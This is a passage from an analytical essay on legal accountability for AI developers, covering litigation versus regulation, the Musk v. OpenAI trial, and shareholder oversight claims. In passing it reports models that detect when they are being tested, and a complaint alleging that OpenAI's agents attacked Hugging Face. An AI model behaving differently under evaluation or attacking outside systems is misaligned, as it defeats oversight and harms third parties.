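Hilbert, who has testified as an expert in litigation over social media algorithms and AI, also argues that ordinary courts lack the technical capacity to judge these systems. Judges and juries can hear expert witnesses, but van der Merwe and colleagues warn that many leading researchers have close ties to the developers. Hilbert wants a specialized agency with its own experts. It could require some systems that might do severe harm to be authorized before release, and would leave the great majority of algorithms to the courts. The National Academy of Engineering's *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) contains an early version of the argument, that "courts are not very good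 at acting like agencies."

### The reply, and the common ground

Those who favor liability answer that an agency would have many of the same problems. It too would have to test models that can detect when they are being tested. Schwarcz and Wolff, who are skeptical of liability, admit that regulators also don't know which safeguards work best. They support mandatory reporting mainly because it would produce the data that both regulators and insurers lack. Van der Merwe and colleagues also accept that companies may find one agency easier to influence than courts in many states.

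The more immediate reply is that there is little regulation to supplement. Bengio and colleagues found that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most risk management was still voluntary. California's frontier AI law relies mainly on disclosure. The federal government restricted two of Anthropic's models in 2026, but it used export controls, which don't give developers a safety standard to plan around. An FDA for AI is only a proposal, whereas an injured person can already sue. Sharkey accepts this and would use products liability during the transition to regulation, partly because the cases would give future regulators information they need to write good rules.

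Both camps want the suits to go ahead now and oppose broad immunity for developers. Weil fought the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and Van der Merwe and colleagues advise against any AI equivalent of Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Both camps accept that ordinary damages cannot deter a catastrophe whose harm exceeds what the company that causes it could pay, so something has to constrain the developer before release. Weil would start with compulsory insurance and might turn to government approval if near misses prove rare, while Van der Merwe and colleagues would start with safety requirements that every developer of sufficiently powerful models has to meet, however safe it believes its models are.

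## The case that lawsuits do more harm than good

Other critics would rather not rely on courts to govern AI. The R Street Institute's *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* argues that lawsuits cost too much, come too late and keep useful products off the market. R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, accepts liability when a defective AI system causes a tangible injury, and it would keep existing consumer protection and civil rights laws. But it objects to new liability laws with open-ended standards, and to letting judges work out the rules for AI case by case. It would prefer industry standards, supervised trials of new products, and disclosure requirements that increase with risk.

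### Rules that arrive after the product

A company that releases a model today has to guess what a jury will count as reasonable care several years from now. R Street, for example, expects developers to follow the strictest possible reading of the vague standards in the AI LEAD Act, a bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley. Large companies could afford the lawyers for this, but small ones might leave the market.

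Carmakers and drug companies have faced the same uncertainty for decades. It is worse in AI because one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third build it into a product, and none of them can predict what share of the blame a court would assign to it. Tort law is also fairly new to software. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, notes that contracts governed nearly all disputes between software companies and their users for almost fifty years. It sees this year's jury verdicts against social media companies as a sign that this period is ending, for AI as well.

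The Foundation expects trial judges to let new legal theories proceed, since they can leave the hard question to an appeals court rather than end a grieving parent's case on a technical point without a trial. But appeals are slow. In the opioid litigation, a federal judge in Ohio accepted a novel public nuisance claim in 2018, and the state's supreme court did not reject the theory until 2024, after some companies had agreed to very large settlements.

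This is a fair criticism of broad negligence claims. It is a much weaker objection to the claims that OpenAI misled the public about its testing, or to a suit against a developer for breaking its own safety framework. A company already knows, without a court ruling, that its statements have to be true, although it may respond to such lawsuits by making fewer statements.

### Juries and unfamiliar risks

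W. Kip Viscusi, a Vanderbilt University economist who has studied product lawsuits for decades, points out in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* that a jury meets someone the product has injured, while the company had to judge the risk to all its customers in advance. Suppose that among a million users, a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice to one and persuades a hundred others to see a doctor in time. The jury will hear from the user who got dangerous advice, but probably not from those the chatbot helped. The Washington Legal Foundation adds that jurors can imagine being a bereaved parent much more easily than a technology executive, and that people who don't understand a technology tend to assume its makers could have foreseen and fixed any problem.

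Viscusi also thinks courts are biased against new technology. With Michael Moore, he found that industries with rapid technological change or many patents had higher liability costs relative to their sales. Bias could explain this finding, but so could new products injuring more people because nobody understands their dangers yet.

Another objection is the size of punitive awards. By 2008, courts had made 100 punitive awards of at least $100 million, including one of $145 billion against cigarette companies in Florida. Viscusi sees almost no connection between these figures and what it would take to make products safer. Appeals courts undo much of the harm, though. *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation* (Viscusi and Hersch, 2010) lists the five largest punitive verdicts against cigarette makers, none of which survived intact. An award of $28 billion fell to $13.8 million after a second trial.

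A large developer can wait for the appeal, but a start-up may have to settle first. The objection is also strong against Weil's plan for punitive damages, which would require a jury to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. It is weaker when the question is whether a company ignored its own staff's warnings, because juries routinely decide questions of that kind.

### Useful products delayed

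Lawsuits can keep useful products off the market, a harm that is easy to overlook because nobody can sue over a product that never came out. Viscusi cites a 1990 report by the National Academy of Sciences which found that the United States had fallen a decade behind Europe in developing new contraceptives, partly because of liability costs. R Street worries that lawsuits will delay driverless cars, which it describes as roughly ten times safer than human drivers. If that figure is right, any delay will lead to more road deaths.

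The statistical evidence is more mixed. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) found that manufacturers innovate more when their expected liability costs are low or moderate, and less when the costs are very high. At the average level in the sample, liability raised research intensity by 15%. Viscusi also cites a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd that credits legal reforms, including limits on damages, with preventing 24,000 accidental deaths over two decades. The study compares states that adopted reforms with states that did not, and the states with reforms may have become safer for other reasons.

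In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading makers of medical devices from 1995 to 2020, when 16 of them faced a total of 37 mass litigations. During a litigation, which typically lasted about seven years, the defendants introduced roughly 40% fewer new products in the category at issue. Their competitors also introduced fewer products in that category, but the drop was smaller. Product introductions recovered soon after the litigation ended, and neither patenting nor other product categories suffered. Devices introduced afterwards also had fewer and less severe safety problems.

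So lawsuits did delay products, but the delay was temporary and improved safety somewhat. A seven-year delay could do more harm in AI, because it would span many generations of models and might affect a much wider range of uses. A company sued over one kind of implant can still improve its other devices, whereas a suit over ChatGPT concerns a model that also writes software and answers medical questions.

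There is little sign of such a slowdown at the leading developers. In *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, Georgetown University law professor Wilf-Townsend (2026) cites a count of 105 copyright suits against AI companies. Yet Anthropic's annualized revenue more than doubled in the first three months of 2026, to nearly $20 billion. Wilf-Townsend argues that slow courts entrench whatever people are already doing. In copyright this helps developers, because judges hesitate to disrupt an industry that has grown so large. In health care it may hurt them, because a company that can't tell what it would owe for an AI tool's mistakes may decide not to use one. Critics may therefore find their best evidence of harm among cautious users of AI rather than among its developers.

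### Policy made by settlement

The critics' democratic objection rests mainly on the tobacco settlements. State attorneys general sued cigarette companies to recover what smoking had cost Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. After Congress failed to write a national settlement into law, the companies and 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement in November 1998. Together with four earlier state settlements, it was worth about $250 billion over 25 years.

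Viscusi and Hersch argue that the tobacco settlement was really a tax. An ordinary settlement pays for past harm, but these payments depended on how many cigarettes the companies went on to sell. They came to about 40 cents a pack, and the companies passed most of the cost on to smokers. The agreement also restricted how the companies could market cigarettes. A small group of attorneys general played the main part in the secret negotiations, and no state legislature ratified the result. Companies that entered the market later also had to pay, although they could not have taken part in the alleged deception. Bulow and Klemperer (1998) thought the deal suited everyone who negotiated it and hurt only consumers. The companies would settle cheaply, the states would raise taxes under another name, and the lawyers could claim fees on the revenue.

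Alabama refused to sue the tobacco companies after one of its deputy attorneys general advised that the litigation would in effect raise taxes without a vote of the legislature. But when the other states settled, Alabama joined the agreement. Viscusi (2002), in *Regulation through Litigation*, argues more generally that policies negotiated this way get less public input than regulations do, and that no one in the negotiations has the job of representing citizens.

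I would be wrong to call the process wholly undemocratic.

Voters elect most attorneys general. Legislatures also voted on part of the deal, because states had to pass laws imposing the payments on new companies before they could share in the money. Viscusi and Hersch had also worried that the agreement would protect the big cigarette makers from competition, but a decade later they found no firm evidence of significant harm.

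A similar deal is possible in AI, now that so many states are suing OpenAI. A joint settlement could set rules on age checks or testing for one of the world's most widely used chatbots, and OpenAI might accept expensive rules more readily if smaller competitors had to follow them too. The objection hardly applies to a family that wins compensation for a death, because the judgment binds only the defendant.

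### Private and social reasons to sue

Even if every judge and jury decided correctly, people might still bring the wrong lawsuits. Shavell (1997) gives two reasons in *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive*. Plaintiffs ignore the legal costs they impose on the defendant and the courts, and they ignore how much the threat of lawsuits makes other people safer. A rival who sues to slow a competitor down has a further private motive.

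*Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process* (Shavell 2003) gives two examples. Both assume strict liability, so a victim who sues is sure to win.

In the first, an accident has a 10% chance of happening and would cost the victim $10,000. No precaution can make it less likely. Suing costs the victim $3,000 and defending costs the injurer $2,000. The victim will sue, because spending $3,000 brings in $10,000. On average these suits cost 10% × $5,000 = $500 per person at risk and prevent no accidents.

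In the second, the harm is only $1,000, again with a 10% chance, but a $10 precaution would cut the chance to 1%. Legal costs are the same. No victim will spend $3,000 to recover $1,000, so nobody sues and the injurer doesn't bother with the precaution. The expected cost to society is 10% × $1,000 = $100. If victims did sue, the injurer would take the precaution, and the total would be:

$10 + 1% × ($1,000 + $3,000 + $2,000) = $70

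Suing would save $30 per person at risk, even though each suit costs five times what the victim lost. In general, suits are worth having when:

chance of harm with the precaution × total legal costs < reduction in the chance × harm − cost of the precaution

The victim's own test is just whether the harm exceeds the victim's legal costs, which is a completely different question.

All of this applies to any lawsuit. Whether there are too many or too few suits over AI depends mostly on whether developers can prevent the harm, and they can usually do something about it. Two OpenAI models scored differently on the manipulation benchmark that Hilbert cites, which suggests that a model's behavior toward vulnerable users depends partly on how the company builds it. Shavell's first example is therefore a poor match for most chatbot injuries.

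Companies lose business when their products hurt customers, so they have reason to be careful even without lawsuits. Shavell thinks product suits may add so little to this pressure that their legal costs outweigh the benefit. But customers have to know about a danger before they can avoid it, and few people who start talking to a chatbot expect it to worsen a mental illness. Shavell acknowledges that market pressure also does nothing for people who aren't customers. With AI, these include people whose bank accounts are emptied with the help of an AI system.

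R Street blames frivolous suits partly on the lack of a rule that the loser pays both sides' legal fees. Such a rule would discourage weak claims brought only to extract a settlement, but Shavell shows that it would not prevent all wasteful suits. In both of his examples the victim has a good claim, so the rule would make suing free. It would encourage the useful suits in the second example, but also the wasteful ones in the first. R Street also estimates that 70 to 80 cents of every dollar spent on the tort system goes to lawyers and overhead, which is more than Shavell's figures suggest.

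### Class actions and public suits

Defenders of litigation can fairly reply to the second example that victims don't have to sue one at a time. Suppose 1,000 people who each lost $1,000 bring a class action, a single case on behalf of everyone in the group. If it costs their side $600,000 and the defendant $400,000, each victim spends $600 to recover $1,000, so the suit is worth bringing. The total cost to society in Shavell's example also falls, from $70 per person at risk to $30.

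Class actions have already worked against one AI developer, Anthropic, which agreed to pay $1.5 billion in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case over pirated material. But a court can decide claims together only if they have enough in common, which is easier to show for copied books than for psychological injuries that differ from user to user. R Street itself points out that arbitration clauses keep many consumers out of court and that the requirements for certifying a class make it very hard to combine harms spread across many people. These obstacles are hard to reconcile with its warning about a flood of litigation, unless they stop cheap, useful suits while lawyers still find it worthwhile to bring expensive ones.

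Attorneys general can avoid these obstacles because they can often bring a case without an injured individual. Some critics of private litigation prefer this route. In *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation* (Progressive Policy Institute, 2025), Goldberg and Hansen oppose laws that would let private lawyers sue over AI violations that hurt nobody and keep the penalties. They say state enforcers already have the tools they need, and they would reserve private suits for people who were injured.

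State attorneys general are best placed to sue over small, scattered harms, but relying on them also lets them negotiate national policy in private, as they did in the tobacco settlement. States could reduce that danger by publishing proposed settlement terms for comment before a judge approves them, and by leaving rules for the rest of the industry to legislatures.

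## Can a founder or donor enforce a company's mission?

*Musk v. OpenAI*, which the court lists as *Musk v. Altman*, is the main test of whether a founder or donor can hold an AI developer to its original mission. Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of turning a charity into a business. He lost on May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, because he had sued too late, so the court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise to him.

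### The gift and the claims

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, according to the judge's account of the record in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. The total included payments of $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million for office rent. In 2017 the founders began to worry that donations would not cover the cost of building advanced AI. Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, while the others leaned toward a for-profit affiliate. That September he told them he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman assured him that they wanted to. Musk left the board in February 2018 but kept paying the rent until September 2020.

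OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into it. Musk first sued in early 2024 for breach of contract (Fortune, 2025). In August 2024 he filed the case that went to trial, and in November he expanded it to 26 claims and added Microsoft as a defendant.

Most of those claims were dismissed or dropped before the trial. In May 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claim that the founders' emails amounted to an express contract (Midpage, 2025). Musk dropped his fraud claims days before the trial, which left two of the original 26 (Fortune, 2026). One was breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust doesn't require a signed contract, but it does require property, a charitable purpose and a sign that the giver meant to create a trust. The other was unjust enrichment, the claim that the defendants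 had kept a benefit they should in fairness give up. Musk also still accused Microsoft of aiding the breach, which required proof that Microsoft knew about it and gave substantial help.

An economist hired by Musk put the damages at $79 billion to $134 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026). The upper figure is about 3,500 times what Musk had donated, because he wanted the defendants to give up their gains, not just refund his gift. He asked for the money to go to OpenAI's charitable arm. He also sought to undo the for-profit structure and remove Altman and Brockman.

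### Who may sue over a charity's purpose

Traditionally, only attorneys general could enforce a charity's purposes, because a charity serves the public and no single person has a right to its benefits. If anyone who disliked a charity's decisions could sue, it might spend its money on lawyers. Donors could not sue because they had already given the money away. But under this rule, a charity can ignore its purpose whenever the attorney general is too busy or unwilling to act.

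California's supreme court loosened the rule in 1964, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*. It allowed suits by people with a "sufficient special interest" in a charitable trust, such as its trustees, and remarked in passing that donors who give for a particular purpose have an interest too. In 2005 a California appeals court let a donor sue the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The donor had endowed a professorship in heart and chest surgery, and UCLA had not appointed anyone qualified to hold it.

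Legal scholars have also changed their view. The 1959 edition of the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of judge-made law, said that the person who creates a charitable trust, called the settlor, could not sue to enforce it. The 2012 edition says the settlor can.

In its October 2025 motion, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk had no standing, that there was no charitable trust to enforce, and that California had never adopted the 2012 Restatement's rule on settlors. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed in January 2026, noting that California courts regularly rely on that edition. She held that Musk had standing both as a settlor and through a special interest, because he had kept the right to advise on how his money was used and had some evidence that he attached conditions to it.

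The UCLA case supports Musk less than it appears to. The surgery donor had agreed terms under which the money would go to another medical school if UCLA failed to meet the conditions, while Musk had emails and text messages. A higher court that wanted to limit donor suits could distinguish the two cases on that basis.

OpenAI also argued that Musk had given up any interest in the part of his donations that went through donor-advised funds. These accounts let a donor take a tax deduction immediately and recommend charities later, but the fund owns the money and can legally ignore the recommendation. The judge replied that the funds had sent the money to OpenAI on Musk's advice. She added that if using an intermediary destroyed standing to sue, a large share of charitable trusts would become much harder to enforce.

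Even a donor with standing has to show that the gift created a trust. A gift for a specific purpose, such as medical research, creates one, but a gift for the charity's general purposes does not. Musk testified that he gave on the conditions that OpenAI would be open source and would remain a nonprofit. OpenAI answered that he had only supported its general mission. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that a donor's conditions can overlap with what the charity already planned to do, but she left the question of whether Musk had set any for trial.

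Few people could use this ruling. Musk was a founder and co-chair who discussed governance before he donated, whereas someone who donates through a website without conditions would probably have nothing to enforce. Most AI developers started as ordinary companies and have no donors.

### From the injunction to the verdict

Musk's best chance of changing OpenAI's structure came before the restructuring. In December 2024 he asked for a preliminary injunction to stop it, which required him to show he was likely to win the case. Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 because whether a trust existed "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She offered instead to hold an expedited trial that fall.

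The judge did not think the claim was frivolous. Fortune (2025) reported that she seemed inclined to block the conversion if a trust existed. Stanford law professor Joseph Grundfest read the ruling similarly in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), saying the judge thought the plan might have a serious flaw but wanted more evidence before ordering such an extreme remedy.

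The trial started on April 27, 2026, six months after OpenAI completed its restructuring. An injunction in 2025 would have preserved a charity's existing structure. By the time of the trial, restoring that structure meant dismantling a company owned mostly by investors and employees. Any plaintiff who tries to stop a developer from restructuring will have this problem, because companies can restructure faster than courts can hold trials.

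Gonzalez Rogers split the trial into a liability phase and a remedies phase, and gave the nine jurors only an advisory role, as reported in the Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026). An advisory jury hears the evidence and gives its opinion, but the judge decides the case.

Musk testified first, and Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also testified. Musk's lawyers relied on his early messages with Altman. In 2015 Musk called governance "critical" and wrote that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later Altman described a "pure play" nonprofit that would develop AI safely and distribute it widely. The lawyers argued that OpenAI had since stripped the nonprofit of meaningful resources while Brockman acquired a stake worth about $30 billion.

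The defense argued that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever, and that Musk had supported a for-profit arm as long as he could control it. In closing arguments, a lawyer for OpenAI said Musk's donations came with no conditions, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The defendants pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the company was worth roughly $200 billion, which made it one of the best-funded charities in the world. That is a good answer to the accusation that they had impoverished the charity, but it doesn't address whether they had agreed to keep its technology open.

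The jury began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on May 18 and had a unanimous verdict by 10:23. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), the jurors answered only the first question on the verdict form, which was about timing. Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted their finding and immediately dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

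### The three-year clock

Musk had three years to sue on the charitable trust claim. In California, that period can begin after the wrong itself, when the plaintiff discovers it or has enough warning that a reasonable person would have discovered it. Musk filed on August 5, 2024, so the claim was too late if he knew or should have known about the wrong before August 5, 2021.

The American Bazaar lists different cut-off dates for the other claims. The date was August 5, 2022 for unjust enrichment, which had a two-year limit, and November 14, 2021 for the claim against Microsoft, which Musk added later.

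The January order on FindLaw contains most of the relevant history:

| Date | What happened | What Musk knew |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Musk threatens to stop funding OpenAI, and his co-founders reassure him | He later testified that he had begun to suspect he was being "swindled" |
| August 2018 | Altman sends Musk draft terms for a for-profit arm | He did not reply |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces the for-profit arm | He asked Altman to state clearly that he had no financial interest in it |
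| After March 2019 | OpenAI moves its staff and most of its intellectual property into the for-profit arm | No evidence suggests that Altman told him about the assets |
| July 2019 | Microsoft announces a $1 billion investment | The announcement was public |
| September 2020 | News reports say Microsoft has an exclusive license to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model | He wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft" |
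| **August 5, 2021** | **Cut-off date for the charitable trust claim** | |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion | He said this deal was what revealed the breach to him |
| August 5, 2024 | Musk sues | |

The jury took less than two hours, which is unsurprising. By the cut-off date, OpenAI's for-profit arm had existed for more than two years, and Musk had complained about Microsoft's influence eleven months before that date.

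Musk replied that he knew about the new structure but not how far it went. Altman had told him in March 2019 that investors in the for-profit arm "should never expect a profit". But investors could receive more than $250 billion before the nonprofit had any share of the remaining returns, and the record contained no evidence that Altman told Musk this. The January 2023 deal let Microsoft receive up to $60 billion, and from 2025 that limit rose by 20% a year, so it would more than double after four increases. Musk's lawyers argued that only terms like these showed what OpenAI had become. Gonzalez Rogers thought the argument was strong enough to need a trial, but the jury rejected it.

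Other donors face the same difficulty. If a company abandons its mission in a single vote, the time limit for suing has a clear starting date, but OpenAI changed in small steps and had a defense for each one. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have answered that the nonprofit was still in control, that investors' returns were capped and that the company's stated priority was its mission. Those answers would have been much less convincing by 2023, but the early warnings had already started the time limit running. A donor therefore has to sue while the evidence is thin or risk losing the right to sue. Reassurance from the charity adds to the problem by encouraging the donor to wait.

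A donor can reduce the risk by putting conditions in a written gift agreement and naming an event that breaks them, such as a transfer of the charity's technology to a company with outside investors. The agreement would help prove that a trust existed and make the date of the breach much easier to establish. It is too late to do this for OpenAI's early donations, but people who fund new AI nonprofits could do it easily.

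Attorneys general have more time to sue than founders or donors. California law gives its attorney general ten years to bring a charitable trust case, so events too old for Musk's 2024 suit were not necessarily too old for a suit by the state.

### What the court did not decide

The verdict settled only that Musk sued too late. The jury did not decide whether his donations created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI breached one, or whether Altman and Brockman enriched themselves unfairly. It did not consider whether Microsoft had helped. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that the jurors also never reached a defense called unclean hands, under which a court can refuse to help a plaintiff who has behaved badly in the same matter. OpenAI had argued that Musk tried to hire away its employees to build a rival.

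The finding was about a deadline, so it doesn't support either side's account of the facts, though both sides spoke as if it did. Musk dismissed the ruling as a "calendar technicality" and said there was no question that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, said the finding confirmed that the suit was a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk is also wrong to treat the deadline as trivial. Time limits exist partly because other people make decisions assuming that nobody will challenge an arrangement, and Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI by the time he sued.

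The trial also did not examine whether OpenAI develops AI safely. Gonzalez Rogers said a court might one day hold a trial about AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial". Although each side accused the other of caring too little about safety, she repeatedly stopped them from presenting evidence about it and did not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it.

Her reasoning was sound for a case about charitable assets, but it also shows that such a suit can do little for safety directly. OpenAI could have kept every promise Musk said it made, remaining a nonprofit and publishing all its models, and still have released a dangerous model. Publishing a powerful model may even increase the danger, because the developer cannot withdraw it afterward.

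### Failed oversight or public examination

If the suit was meant to hold OpenAI to its mission, it failed. OpenAI completed its restructuring while the case was pending, and no one lost a job or paid damages. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofit governance rules. Musk could afford years of litigation and had known the defendants for a decade, yet he lost before the jury reached the main question. Ordinary donors would have less money and less evidence. Musk also ran a competing AI company, which gave OpenAI an easy way to question his motives.

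Others can reasonably say that the trial was still worth having. It put OpenAI's leaders on the witness stand and included hundreds of pieces of evidence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The evidence included Brockman's private notes about turning OpenAI into a for-profit. No regulator had questioned the company's executives in public about how it left its nonprofit origins. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had negotiated terms for the restructuring, but without a trial.

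Some observers had expected the case to matter mainly for this reason. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jeremy Kahn of Fortune, who said most legal analysts considered Musk's claims weak. Kahn had long assumed that the lawsuit itself was the point, whether or not Musk won.

A case can reveal information without producing an enforceable result, so the two readings are compatible. But the evidence came out only because the claims survived until trial. Donor standing therefore matters even to people who doubt that a donor will ever win. If Gonzalez Rogers had ruled in January 2026 that donors have no standing, the executives would never have testified in open court.

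### The appeal and the remaining claims

Musk announced on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (The Decoder, 2026). The Ninth Circuit had issued no reported decision by early December 2026. Some claims in the case are still outstanding, and federal appeals courts ordinarily wait until the trial judge has resolved every claim, unless the judge enters a separate judgment on some of them.

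Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when Musk should have known of the alleged wrongdoing was a question of fact, and she saw substantial evidence for the jury's answer. Musk would do better to argue that she made a legal error, for example in her instructions to the jury on how to decide when the time limit for suing began.

The outstanding claims have little to do with OpenAI's mission. In April 2025 the judge reserved a second phase of the case for Musk's allegations of antitrust violations, unfair competition and false advertising, and for OpenAI's counterclaims against him for unfair competition and interference with its business. She appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). Later in July she issued an order that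 could lead to a hearing on the antitrust claims, though Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, note that she has been skeptical of them. After the trial she remarked on how much competition the AI industry has, which is a discouraging sign for a monopoly claim.

Musk's companies are also suing OpenAI in Texas, in a case that does not depend on any promise made to donors. They accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolize the market for AI chatbots. Apple settled in September 2026, and a jury in Fort Worth will hear the case against OpenAI in March 2027, according to *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese financial news report by 华尔街见闻.

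### A ruling that would settle the question

Gonzalez Rogers's decision on standing does not bind other judges, and the appeal might not produce one that does. The Ninth Circuit would have to decide whether Musk had suffered an injury of his own before ruling on anything else, including whether he met the deadline, because a federal court has no power to decide a case without such an injury. It might therefore settle whether a donor who gives through a donor-advised fund loses the right to sue. But if it upheld the dismissal because Musk sued too late, it would not need to decide whether California law lets donors enforce a charity's purpose.

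Only the California Supreme Court can settle whether the state's law lets a donor who gave for a specific purpose sue without the attorney general, and the Ninth Circuit can ask it to do so. For the ruling to be useful, the court would also have to decide what counts as a specific purpose when the only evidence is a series of emails, and how the law treats charities that, like OpenAI, operate in California but are incorporated in Delaware. Judge Gonzalez Rogers held that California's law applied to OpenAI, but another court could disagree.

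The court would also need to decide when the deadline to sue starts running for a gradual change. California courts sometimes treat each breach of a recurring duty as a new wrong with its own deadline. If that applied to charitable trusts, a donor who did nothing about the 2019 subsidiary could still have challenged the 2025 restructuring. If it doesn't, a charity could abandon its purpose in stages, and its donors could no longer sue once three years had passed since the first stage that should have alarmed them.

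## Can shareholders hold a board to its safety promises?

At a company like Anthropic, which never had donors, the nearest equivalent to a donor like Musk is a shareholder. A shareholder who thinks the board has broken a safety promise can claim that the directors failed to balance profit against the company's public purpose, that they ignored a central risk, or that the company misled investors. Claims against directors are usually derivative, meaning that shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. In a securities fraud suit, investors sue to recover their own losses.

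### The duty to balance profit and purpose

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. They don't have to put any of these first. Latsonas notes in *The Punctilio of Humanity* (2026) that Delaware's courts have not yet defined what this balance requires.

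Delaware's corporate statute gives directors a lot of protection. A decision satisfies the duty to balance if the directors were informed, had no personal conflict of interest, and did not choose something that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. A board that reads a worrying safety report and releases the model anyway will usually pass this test. The state also lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith, and a failure to balance does not count as bad faith unless the company's charter says it does. So a shareholder who won would normally get a court order but no money.

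Few shareholders could sue while Anthropic was private. The statute requires that plaintiffs together own at least 2% of the shares. When Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May (Anthropic, 2026), that stake would have been worth $19.3 billion. If a company is listed on a stock exchange, plaintiffs need only $2 million of shares when that is less than 2%. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and $2 million buys about 24,100 of them at the offering price of $83 (Anthropic, 2026). The company was worth $1.5 trillion that day, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), so plaintiffs now need to own only slightly more than a millionth of it.

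The people the company promises to benefit cannot sue. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit. Anthropic's stated beneficiary is humanity, so without this rule anyone could sue its board. Latsonas writes that enforcement falls to shareholders and, in principle, to Delaware's attorney general.

Members of the public have to sue under some other law. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business under California's unfair competition statute. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Their claim doesn't depend on any company's charter, but they will have to show that they themselves lost money or property.

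Gad Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, doubts that organizing as a public benefit corporation changes much. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly connect it to long-term value, and courts rarely second-guess them. The same deference protects directors who spend very little. The public benefit form probably matters most when someone offers to buy the company. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, whose directors could not have turned down Musk's very high offer just because they distrusted him. A public benefit corporation's board could weigh that concern.

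### Ignoring a central risk

An oversight claim accuses directors of failing in bad faith to monitor a central risk. Lawyers call it a Caremark claim, after a 1996 Delaware case about a health care company. The plaintiff must show that the directors either made no real effort to set up a reporting system or had one and knowingly ignored its warnings. Poor monitoring is not enough, and judges dismiss most of these claims early.

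*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is the best-known exception. Listeria in ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries killed three people in 2015. The board had no food safety committee and no regular schedule for discussing the subject, and its minutes did not mention the warnings managers had received. Delaware's Supreme Court let the suit proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream. The case settled for $60 million.

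Two years later a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. No board committee was responsible for airplane safety. The judge also found it plausible that directors had treated the first crash as a publicity problem and left the plane's safety to management. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to the company, and Boeing agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience.

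Safety is at least as central to a frontier AI developer as it was to Blue Bell, but the developer's board is unlikely to have ignored it as completely. OpenAI has a safety and security committee, for example. A shareholder would do better to follow the Boeing case and focus on how the board responded to a first serious incident. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by the four nonprofits, alleges that OpenAI took days to discover its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. If a similar incident followed and the minutes showed that directors had barely discussed the July attack, a shareholder's claim would look much stronger.

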